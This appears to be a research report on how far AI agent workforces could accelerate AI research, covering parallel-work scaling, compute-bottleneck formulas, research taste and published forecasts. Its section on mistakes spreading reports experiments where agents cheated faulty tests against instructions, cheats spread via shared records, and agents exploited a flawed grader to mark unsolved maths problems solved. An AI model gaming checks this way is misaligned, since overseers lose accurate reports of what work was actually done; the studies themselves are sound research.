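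Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of workers multiplied by the logarithm of time. They estimated the effect of extra workers using one model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the estimate carried over well to that model's successor. This suggests that the benefit of extra workers depends more on how a system organises them than on the model, which fits Trammell's idea of a separate technology for parallel work. The formula can't be used to look for his ceiling, because it is built so that the score approaches 100 with enough workers, however little time they have.

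These results also make large teams look better in one respect, because every new worker came with a GPU. A laboratory that adds researchers without adding compute for experiments should expect a smaller gain.

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, tested the sharing of papers between whole laboratories, each a group of AI agents that planned experiments, ran them and wrote papers. The laboratories looked for ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to raise its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 70.2%. Three laboratories worked at the same time and could read one another's papers on a shared server. Together they wrote 120 papers, and their best method reached 79.8%. One laboratory working alone wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2%.

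Doing three times the work cost $280 instead of $92 and added 1.6 percentage points, or eight problems out of 500. The best of 120 attempts would usually beat the best of 40 by luck alone. Schmidgall and Moor ran three more single laboratories, which averaged 77.4%, compared with 78.7% for the three parallel ones.

The gain in time was larger. The parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory took 23. Even if that count is seven papers per laboratory, the three together needed 21, so overlap wasted little work early on. Later they sometimes tested the same ideas, and most of the extra spending went into a small final improvement. In a separate test, a laboratory that couldn't read even its own earlier papers stalled below 74%.

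Sharing experience doesn't always help. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents an hour to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. The agents worked independently, shared their experience, or shared it and had specialised roles. The test covered four kernels and two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna failed on one kernel under all three arrangements.

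In the other seven cases, sharing alone produced a faster kernel than independent work five times and a slower one twice. Both slower kernels involved Luna, and the worse one took 31% longer to run. Sharing with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven cases, with running times 2% to 28% shorter than with independent work.

Zhou and colleagues point out that sharing can make agents' ideas more alike, and that a finding that holds for one program can mislead an agent working on another. Their system therefore has a leader agent that passes supported findings to any agent that might use them, but sends an unsolved problem to only one additional agent so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same wrong diagnosis. The results fit this explanation, but they come from single runs, and the comparison didn't hold total computing power equal or isolate the effect of the agents' roles.

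None of these tests used more than eight workers or three laboratories. They support a fairly high λ for small teams that share their results and keep some variety, but the workforces in the published forecasts are thousands of times larger.

### When a mistake spreads

Bad work spreads through a shared record as easily as good work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

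Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

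An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then read the record still cheated, because it contained a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, particularly before the system had accepted a cheat. One warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing carried a label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest, though part of that difference may arise because some problems are probably easier to cheat on. No agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem.

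The experiments cover only programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But something similar has happened without a planted cheat. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. They solved 37 correctly in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the trick spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. By the grader's count, the team had almost doubled its pace.

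λ doesn't capture this kind of loss. When two researchers duplicate each other's work, the second result is worth nothing. A false result that others build on is worth less than nothing, because somebody has to find it and redo the work that relied on it.

Copies also tend to behave alike, whether well or badly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A laboratory staffed entirely by Opus 5.5 might therefore avoid this problem, while one staffed by Luna could lose most of a team's work to a single bad example. A human workforce of the same size would be unlikely to reach either extreme.

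Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The Meta experiments suggest how much such checks help, although the main problem there was bugs and lucky results, not deliberate cheating. When the agents reported their own scores, eight workers beat 56.8% of human competitors after 24 hours, the same share as a single worker whose scores came from the hidden data. After 72 hours, the eight workers were 7 points behind the single worker.

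## How much more research labour speeds up progress when experiments are limited

If a laboratory starts another thousand copies of an AI researcher, it gets more thinking, coding and analysis but no more chips for testing ideas, so all the copies have to share its existing compute for experiments.

Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a public product.

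The pace of research therefore depends on two separate inputs, labour and experiment compute. Two standard economic formulas for combining such inputs give similar answers when labour grows fourfold but very different ones when it grows 900-fold.

### Two formulas for the pace of research

The Cobb-Douglas formula raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

**pace = L^α × C^(1 − α)**

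*Pace* is the speed of software progress, *L* is serial-equivalent labour and *C* is experiment compute, all relative to today's levels. The labour exponent, *α*, is between 0 and 1. The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

Davidson and Houlden apply this formula to the scenario of 30 copies per researcher, each working 30 times as fast. They use an α of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, and they hold experiment compute at today's level:

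**30^0.5 × 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.5 × 30^0.3 ≈ 5.5 × 2.8 ≈ 15**

The extra speed makes software progress 5.5 times as fast, and the extra copies multiply that by 2.8. The 0.3 in the second term already combines λ with α, so treating it as λ and applying α again would give only 9x.

In the scenario, the copies run on additional chips. If a laboratory instead had to run them on a fifth of its experiment compute, the pace would be multiplied by 0.8^0.5, or about 0.89, and the 15x would fall to about 13.6x, a small loss compared with the labour gained.

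With Cobb-Douglas, more labour always helps, however few experiments a laboratory can run. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula allows for a hard limit:

**pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

*ρ* describes how easily one input replaces the other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes, at 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and below 0 research needs some of each. (The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ).) The weights of one half give labour and compute equal importance at the starting point.

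If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.4 this ceiling is 2^2.5, so even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software progress more than about six times as fast.

The table shows how the ceiling changes with ρ. The last two columns apply the formula to a fourfold increase in labour and to the 30-by-30 scenario, with λ set to 0.6.

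| ρ | Ceiling | Pace with 4x labour | Pace in the 30-by-30 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x | 1.6x | 2.0x |
| −0.5 | 4x | 1.8x | 3.5x |
| −0.4 | 6x | 1.8x | 4.3x |
| −0.2 | 32x | 1.9x | 7.5x |
| −0.15 | 102x | 1.9x | 8.9x |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | none | 2.0x | 15x |

The third column barely changes, so the moderate gains that companies had seen by 2026 are very weak evidence of where the ceiling is. Two people could agree about the effect of today's AI and still disagree by a factor of seven about the effect of full automation.

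The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With ρ at −0.4, a weight of 0.3 raises the ceiling to 20x, and a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 2.4x.

### Does a number from manufacturing apply to AI research?

The −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Writers at Epoch AI used it to illustrate how a shortage of compute could stop AI from rapidly improving its own software. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. He thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

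One reason is that the studies behind these estimates often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not of workers becoming much smarter or 30 times as fast.

A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well until it reorganises, which takes time. This may be why long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. Davidson points out that AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

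Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible for AI research, which would rule out any ρ below about −0.3. A lab with abundant labour could make do with fewer, smaller experiments and optimise every part of its software, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable options. He bases his view of the ceiling on conversations with researchers, so someone who expects smaller savings can accept a lower one.

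Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula in the comments on historical grounds. Compute for AI experiments had grown roughly 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour working on frontier AI had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were as low as −0.4, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that extra compute hardly helped, yet companies were still buying as much compute as they could.

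Davidson accepted this as an argument against the simple version of the formula, but he thought another version was less vulnerable to it. In that version, research may need *near-frontier experiments*, each using, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training run. Training runs have grown about as fast as the compute available for experiments, or faster, so the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run has hardly risen. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the frontier run in the same proportion.

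Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Some of Forethought's interviewees doubted that they always do. One cited training a model on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. But human researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might learn to do it better. Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress. A commenter replied that each company might still be running as many as before.

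Davidson's range for ρ gives 7.5x to 15x in the 30-by-30 scenario, so on his view a shortage of compute would do little to slow the early stages of automation but would matter more later. He gave a 10–40% chance that, without new hardware, AI could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

### What the companies' spending can tell us

One way to measure σ for AI research itself is to look at how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change how much it buys per employee.

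Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ directly by measuring how much research compute per employee rose when wages rose relative to the price of compute.

Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in relative wages went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. Any σ above 1 means labour and compute are substitutes. When they repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

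The same 27 observations support both the first σ and a σ of 0. With equal weights, the first σ would make progress about 79 times as fast in the 30-by-30 scenario, while a σ of 0 would not speed it up at all.

The data are also too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts research compute at nine times the compute used in final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because the assumption itself fixes the number of frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

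The wages are partly guesses from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. At 0.89, labour and compute would no longer be substitutes.

The study shows that the dispute depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. If they do, the second estimate is closer to the truth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and call the evidence mixed. Whitfill and Wu later wrote a paper with Cunningham in which they describe their own findings as inconclusive. In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't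 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Companies could narrow the range by publishing how much experiment compute they use for each kind of research and how this has changed. Controlled trials would be better still, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run some. A laboratory could run one by giving randomly chosen teams more compute or more AI labour and comparing their progress.

### From labour to overall progress

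Faster software progress doesn't speed up AI progress as a whole by the same factor, because some of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research converts one into the other in two steps:

1. Algorithmic progress speeds up by labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With four times the labour and the same compute, this is 4^0.55, or about 2.15x.
2. Algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and growth in training compute for the rest. Overall progress therefore speeds up by ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75x.

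Labour here means serial labour acceleration, so the conversion doesn't need λ. Greenblatt considers Cobb-Douglas a reasonable approximation for increases of up to about 30-fold, but he is unsure of the exponents and finds labour exponents of both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Labour exponent | Algorithmic progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
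|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The labour needed to double overall progress varies nearly sixfold across this range. Even the lowest exponent gives less than the roughly 40x that Anthropic implied alongside its staff survey. Reaching 40x would require an exponent of about 0.25.

The share of progress that comes from software affects the overall speed-up more as labour grows. Davidson and Houlden put this share at one half, so their 15x speed-up in software progress becomes about 8x overall. With Greenblatt's figure of two thirds, the same 15x becomes about 10x.

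### What five researchers expected

The Forethought interviews, held in March 2024, covered overall progress with the company's compute growing at its usual rate. The interviewees estimated how long the AI workforce would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Interviewee | Ordinary progress, and the time it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2–2.5x; 3x |
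| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10x; 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3x; 5–10x |

The geometric mean of the interviewees' overall answers is about 5x. They disagreed about the size of the speed-up and how it would change over time. Interviewees 1 and 5 expected it to grow, while interviewee 4 expected it to fade after a fast start.

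Forethought also asked about separate sources of improvement, such as experiments without bugs, better experimental designs, smaller experiments and better allocation of people and chips. Multiplying each interviewee's answers together and averaging across the five gives about 14x. Interviewee 3 raises this average a lot, with four answers that multiply to at least 400x, although the same person put the overall speed-up at 20x. Interviewee 1's answers multiply to only about 1.9x.

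Multiplying also counts some gains twice. If a researcher catches a bug before a run starts, stopping that run early can't save the same computing time again. Most of the answers also concern only the experimental part of a project. The 5x is therefore the better summary of what these people believed, though the sample was only five people from Forethought's professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

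### AI 2027's multipliers

AI 2027 assigns a progress multiplier to each of its four milestones. A multiplier of 5 means a company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume almost no growth in compute.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | Guesses about separate gains from abundant coding |
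| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | Small surveys, combined with guesses |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | A tenfold gain from better research taste |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | A further eightfold gain, mostly guesswork |

For the superhuman coder, they guessed that a company could speed up research 1.5 to 3 times by moving its chips to whichever project needs them most. At present, giving one team all the chips would leave many idle while the team wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the team could start its next experiment as soon as the last one finished. They included smaller speedups from running smaller experiments, wasting less and running more elaborate experiments, and a slight reduction for the copies' lack of variety. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

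The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. They recognised that the 417 figure was also a reason to suspect that 5 was too high for the coder.

The calculation behind the 26 starts with compute. If everyone at a company works 30 times as fast and the chips stay the same, each person has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. Six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which needs more compute, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Working 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency gives a speedup of about 7x.

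If research keeps 40% of its pace with a tenth of the compute, the Cobb-Douglas exponents are 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. The labour exponent is close to Greenblatt's 0.55, but the match doesn't strongly confirm either figure because the 40% is an adjusted guess.

Three further steps raise the 7x to 26x. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies the pace by 3, and making everyone as good as the company's best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. The copies' shared blind spots then cut the total roughly in half. The other method starts with the 5x from Forethought's interviews, doubles it to convert overall progress into software progress, and multiplies by the same 2.5, which gives 25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, though using the 2.5 in both explains part of the agreement.

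The larger multipliers depend almost entirely on research taste. Their survey gave a ratio of 3.25 between the best researcher's taste and the median's. Squaring that ratio gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Extending the calculation to artificial superintelligence gave a further factor of about 18, which they cut to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

Greenblatt thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high. The AI 2027 forecasters replaced this model in December 2025, so the four numbers are most useful as a record of how careful forecasters reasoned in early 2025.

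Davidson and Houlden compared several of these estimates for the 30-by-30 scenario. All of them refer to software progress:

- 5x from AI 2027's list of gains for the superhuman coder, which is roughly comparable to the AI in the scenario
- 10x from Forethought's interviewees when asked outright
- 15x from the Cobb-Douglas formula
- 21x from AI 2027's 7x for speed and 3x for numbers
- 28x from the interviewees' answers about separate sources

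They settled on a range of 2x to 32x with a median of 8x. They chose a median below most of the estimates partly because weaker AI systems would have found the easiest improvements before full automation. A range that wide seems right, because so much of the list comes from the same few surveys and people.

### Three imaginary companies

To make any of these estimates, people have to imagine a workforce that nobody has seen. Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, in their AI Futures Project post, suggest thinking about a worse workforce first. They compare three companies with the same total compute.

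| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Today's mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | Everyone near the level of the best |

SlowCorp has to use a year's worth of compute in a week, so its people would barely have time to write the code for their experiments, let alone think about the results. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of NormalCorp's time, which would make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive.

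AutomatedCorp is the post's company of AI researchers, and the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Greenblatt argues that if moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies progress by at least ten, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp probably does too, and his best guess is about 20x. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely slowed but AutomatedCorp would hardly benefit has to explain why today's staff happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

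The CES formula can explain how a person could believe that slower researchers would be a disaster and still expect little from faster ones. Greenblatt and Lifland's λ values are 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With these values and no adjustment for quality, Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents makes NormalCorp 12 to 13 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp 12 to 13 times as fast as NormalCorp. With ρ at −0.4, NormalCorp would be about 37 times as fast as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp would be only about four times as fast as NormalCorp.

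Companies divide their budgets between salaries and compute, so they may already be close to the balance at which both are useful. If so, a large shift in either direction would waste the more plentiful input. Greenblatt doubts that this effect is large. He sees no reason to think that today's balance is special, because experiment compute has changed by many powers of ten without becoming useless, and companies can't buy much faster or much better people.

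Other differences between the two steps could also break the comparison:

- **Overlap.** Greenblatt and Lifland allow for growing losses from parallel work by making SlowCorp only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp is 50 times larger.
- **Starting costs.** A week is an unnaturally short time for a project, which makes SlowCorp look worse than it should.
- **The best people.** SlowCorp loses its stars, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to their level. If a few stars make most of the important choices, losing them does more harm than adding thousands of equals does good.
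- **Limits on good choices.** Researchers may already choose experiments almost as well as anyone could.

Greenblatt answers the last point with a thought experiment about aliens who are as slow and limited as SlowCorp's staff but have our chips. They too could conclude that their research was close to its limits, and they would be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that returns must stop here, but only experiments that vary the amount of labour could show where they do stop.

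### Does the slowest step set the pace?

The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that very large multipliers require AI to speed up almost everything. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no help with the last 10. Those 10 activities still take at least 1% of the original time, so research can't go more than 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the rest.

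Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this argument. If AI chose much better experiments, fewer would be needed, so the pace of research could more than double even if AI did nothing to speed up running them, which is half the work. According to the post, good choices can indeed make up for some slow steps, but probably not all of them, and good judgement about experiments will probably arrive late, after AI has already taken over the coding.

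In the comments, Greenblatt pointed out that the example doesn't fit AI 2027's later milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job by definition, so even if it is no better than people at the 10 hardest activities, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time. The limit in the example then rises from 100x to 3,000x. The post's author agreed that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones.

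The objection is still sound for AI that can't do part of the job. If a person has to choose every experiment, that person limits the pace, and a thousand fast copies waiting for each decision add little. Companies were in this situation during 2026, and it could last for years if the missing skills are hard to train.

Greenblatt's reply also covers only thinking steps. He compares AI research with pure mathematics, where a huge number of fast copies of the best mathematicians could plausibly make progress more than 1,000 times as fast, because they would rarely have to wait for a machine. AI researchers do have to wait, and Greenblatt agrees that compute could be a very important limit. He thinks much better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He bases this partly on how much better the best researchers already are than the median.

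Some of the waiting depends more on how long training takes than on how many chips a laboratory has. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month run would span two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and its methods would be badly out of date before it finished. A laboratory could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, or by shortening runs with more efficient algorithms. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

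## A complete estimate, worked through

The imaginary company in the AI Futures Project post is a good example to work through because the post gives most of the inputs. The company replaces 4,000 human researchers with 200,000 AI instances. Each instance is about as good as the best human and 50 times as fast, a figure that already includes working nights and weekends. The table compares the company's pace with the pace its human staff would have achieved.

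| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number of researchers | 200,000 ÷ 4,000 | 50x |
| Speed of each researcher | nights and weekends included | 50x |
| Raw research labour | 50 × 50 | 2,500x |
| Serial-equivalent labour | 50 × 50^0.3 | 162x |
| Software progress, Cobb-Douglas | 162^0.5 | 12.7x |
| Software progress, CES with ρ = −0.4 | (½ × 162^−0.4 + ½)^−2.5 | 4.2x |
| Cobb-Douglas with a taste gain of 4 | (162 × 4)^0.5 | 25x |
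| CES with a taste gain of 4 | (½ × 162^−0.4 + ½ × 4^−0.4)^−2.5 | 13.5x |

The λ of 0.3 is the post's value for a company growing from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers. The taste gain of 4 is roughly the gap between the median and the best researcher at a leading company. Experiment compute stays at its old level, so the AI researchers have to run on additional chips.

Overlap between the copies reduces the 2,500 by a factor of about 15. The fixed supply of experiments then reduces it by another factor of 13 under Cobb-Douglas or 39 under CES. Better taste partly offsets these reductions, raising the estimate by a factor of 2 or 3.3.

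### Where research taste enters the formula

Taste helps more under CES because the company is already close to the limit of what its experiments allow. With ρ at −0.4, more labour alone can make progress at most 5.7 times as fast, and the company has reached 4.2 times. At that point, 1% more labour speeds up progress by only 0.12%, while 1% more experiment compute speeds it up by 0.88%. A taste gain of 4 has the same effect as quadrupling experiment compute, so it raises the limit to about 23 times.

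An estimate that treats taste as extra labour misses most of this.

| How the taste gain of 4 enters | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12.7x | 4.2x |
| As four times as many copies | 15.7x | 4.4x |
| As copies that work four times as fast | 25x | 4.7x |
| As four times the experiment compute | 25x | 13.5x |
| As a fourfold increase in the final pace | 51x | 16.6x |

Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, it makes no difference whether the 4 multiplies speed or compute, but nearly all of the benefit disappears under CES if it multiplies speed.

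The last line follows Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that better taste speeds up research proportionally. Where to apply the taste gain depends partly on how it was measured. Jaffe and Sherburn measure it in computing time, so a TasteVal result applies to experiment compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked survey respondents how much faster research would go, so those answers apply to the final pace.

Treating taste as compute probably underestimates its value slightly. A company with four times the chips would have to write and analyse four times as many experiments, whereas better judgement gets more out of the same number. The difference matters less when labour is abundant and experiments are the bottleneck, as the CES column shows.

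Jaffe and Sherburn also add taste to the model of self-sustaining progress by Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues left taste out and estimated the feedback at about 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 15% needed for progress to sustain itself. At TasteVal's recent rate, each point also adds about 16% to effective experiment compute. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would then sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider for the returns to more capable AI labour. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

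### Which inputs matter most

The two values of ρ in the worked case are close to opposite ends of the range under debate. A value of −0.2 is a reasonable middle, because it is at the edge of the range Davidson prefers in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and within the range economists have estimated for other industries. With ρ at −0.2 and everything else unchanged, software progress is 18 times as fast. The next table changes one input at a time from this case.

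| Input | Range | Software progress | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | 1 to 16 | 6.8x to 45x | 6.5 |
| ρ | −1 to 0 | 7.8x to 25x | 3.3 |
| Speed | 10 to 100 | 10x to 23x | 2.2 |
| λ | 0.2 to 0.7 | 16x to 29x | 1.8 |
| Copies | 20,000 to 2 million | 14x to 23x | 1.6 |

The number of copies matters least, although it is the figure people quote most often. A hundredfold difference in copies changes the result by a factor of only 1.6. Progress speeds up by 7% if the number of copies doubles, by 24% if their speed doubles and by 58% if their taste doubles.

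A company could therefore gain by running fewer, faster copies, even if it lost a lot of output. At 2026 prices for fast modes, an instance that is 2.5 times as fast costs five times as much per hour. If it also completed tasks 2.5 times as fast, the company could run 40,000 instances at 125 times human speed on the same budget. Its raw labour would halve, but software progress would be 21 times as fast instead of 18 times.

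The ranking depends on the ranges, and the range for taste is generous. A taste of 1 means the AI researchers choose experiments no better than the old staff did, and 16 puts them well above the best human. With a range of 2 to 6.25, the result would vary only from 11x to 25x, and ρ would matter most. ρ also matters more if taste does not improve. Moving it from −1 to 0 would then raise the result from 2x to 12.7x, because the company would depend more on replacing experiments with labour.

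The range for ρ could easily be wider too. Whitfill and Wu got two very different estimates from the same data, and using them here would give 4x and 61x.

The equal weights on labour and compute are another assumption, and in the table they affect the result more than ρ does. A labour weight of 0.3 gives 9x and 0.7 gives 39x. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the weights from a company's accounts. If a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input increases by 1%. In one estimate they cite, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. A labour weight of one third would lower the estimate from 18x to about 10x.

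They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would be easy to run, and the answers would help narrow down both the weights and ρ.

### A low, a middle and a high case

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 60,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Speed | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Raw research labour | 225x | 2,500x | 2,500x |
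| λ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Taste gain | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| ρ | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| **Software progress** | **5x** | **18x** | **59x** |
| **Overall AI progress** | **4x** | **12x** | **39x** |

The last line assumes that software supplies two thirds of ordinary AI progress and that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

In the low case, the AI researchers need roughly ten times as many tokens for each task, so the same chips supply the labour of 900,000 people instead of 10 million. The speed of 15 is the product of Greenblatt's factors of 5 for direct speed and 3 for working hours, without his allowances for better coordination and for handing work to faster models. λ is the average Sequeira and Neves found across economic studies, and ρ comes from manufacturing. The taste gain is only 2 because a company's best people already make many of its important choices, so raising everyone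 else to their level helps less.

The high case uses Greenblatt's median for λ. It keeps the number of copies at 200,000 because the company puts its efficiency gains into better researchers rather than more of them. Its taste gain of 8 is twice that of the best human. The AI Futures Project post suggests that a company with this many top-level researchers could get there by instead running fewer who are much better than any human, if letting models reason for longer greatly improves their work.

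Setting ρ to 0 assumes that the company can find ways around a shortage of experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post introducing the AI Futures Model, points out that a company with vast labour could move to research that needs less experiment compute. The model leaves this out, which Eli Lifland gives as a reason to expect faster progress than the model predicts.

Every setting in the low case lowers the estimate, and every setting in the high case raises it. It's less likely that all the settings would lean the same way than that any one of them would, but the structure of the formula could also be wrong, so the two cases shouldn't be read as the ends of a confidence interval.

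The middle case is close to Greenblatt's best guess of about 20x for the same company. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both figures start from the same workforce. A slightly better test is to run the 30-by-30 scenario with the middle settings and no taste gain, which gives 5.7x, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 8x.

For another comparison, Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's work that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast in 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much.

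If software supplies two thirds of progress, the 1.7x implies that software was advancing about twice as fast as it would have without AI. With ρ at −0.2 and no taste gain, doubling the pace requires 4.7 times the labour. The middle case has 162 times the labour, so it extends the formula far beyond anything observed. The 2026 figure is slight evidence against a ρ of −1, because at that value labour alone could never quite double the pace of software progress.

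### From a starting speed to a year of progress

All three cases describe the pace just after the AI researchers start work. Afterwards, better software gives the company more and better researchers, while new ideas get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden combine the two effects in one formula:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

*r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of copies doubles, and they set it at 0.3. In their model, software doubled every three months before automation, so with an 18x speed-up, the first doubling takes about five days.

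They think *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so the pace rises only slowly. If *r* stayed at 0.4, the eleventh doubling would take 23 times as long as the first, and a pace that started at 18x would fade within months. If *r* stayed at 3.6, the eleventh doubling would take less than a quarter as long as the first. The full model also lowers *r* as software approaches its physical limits.

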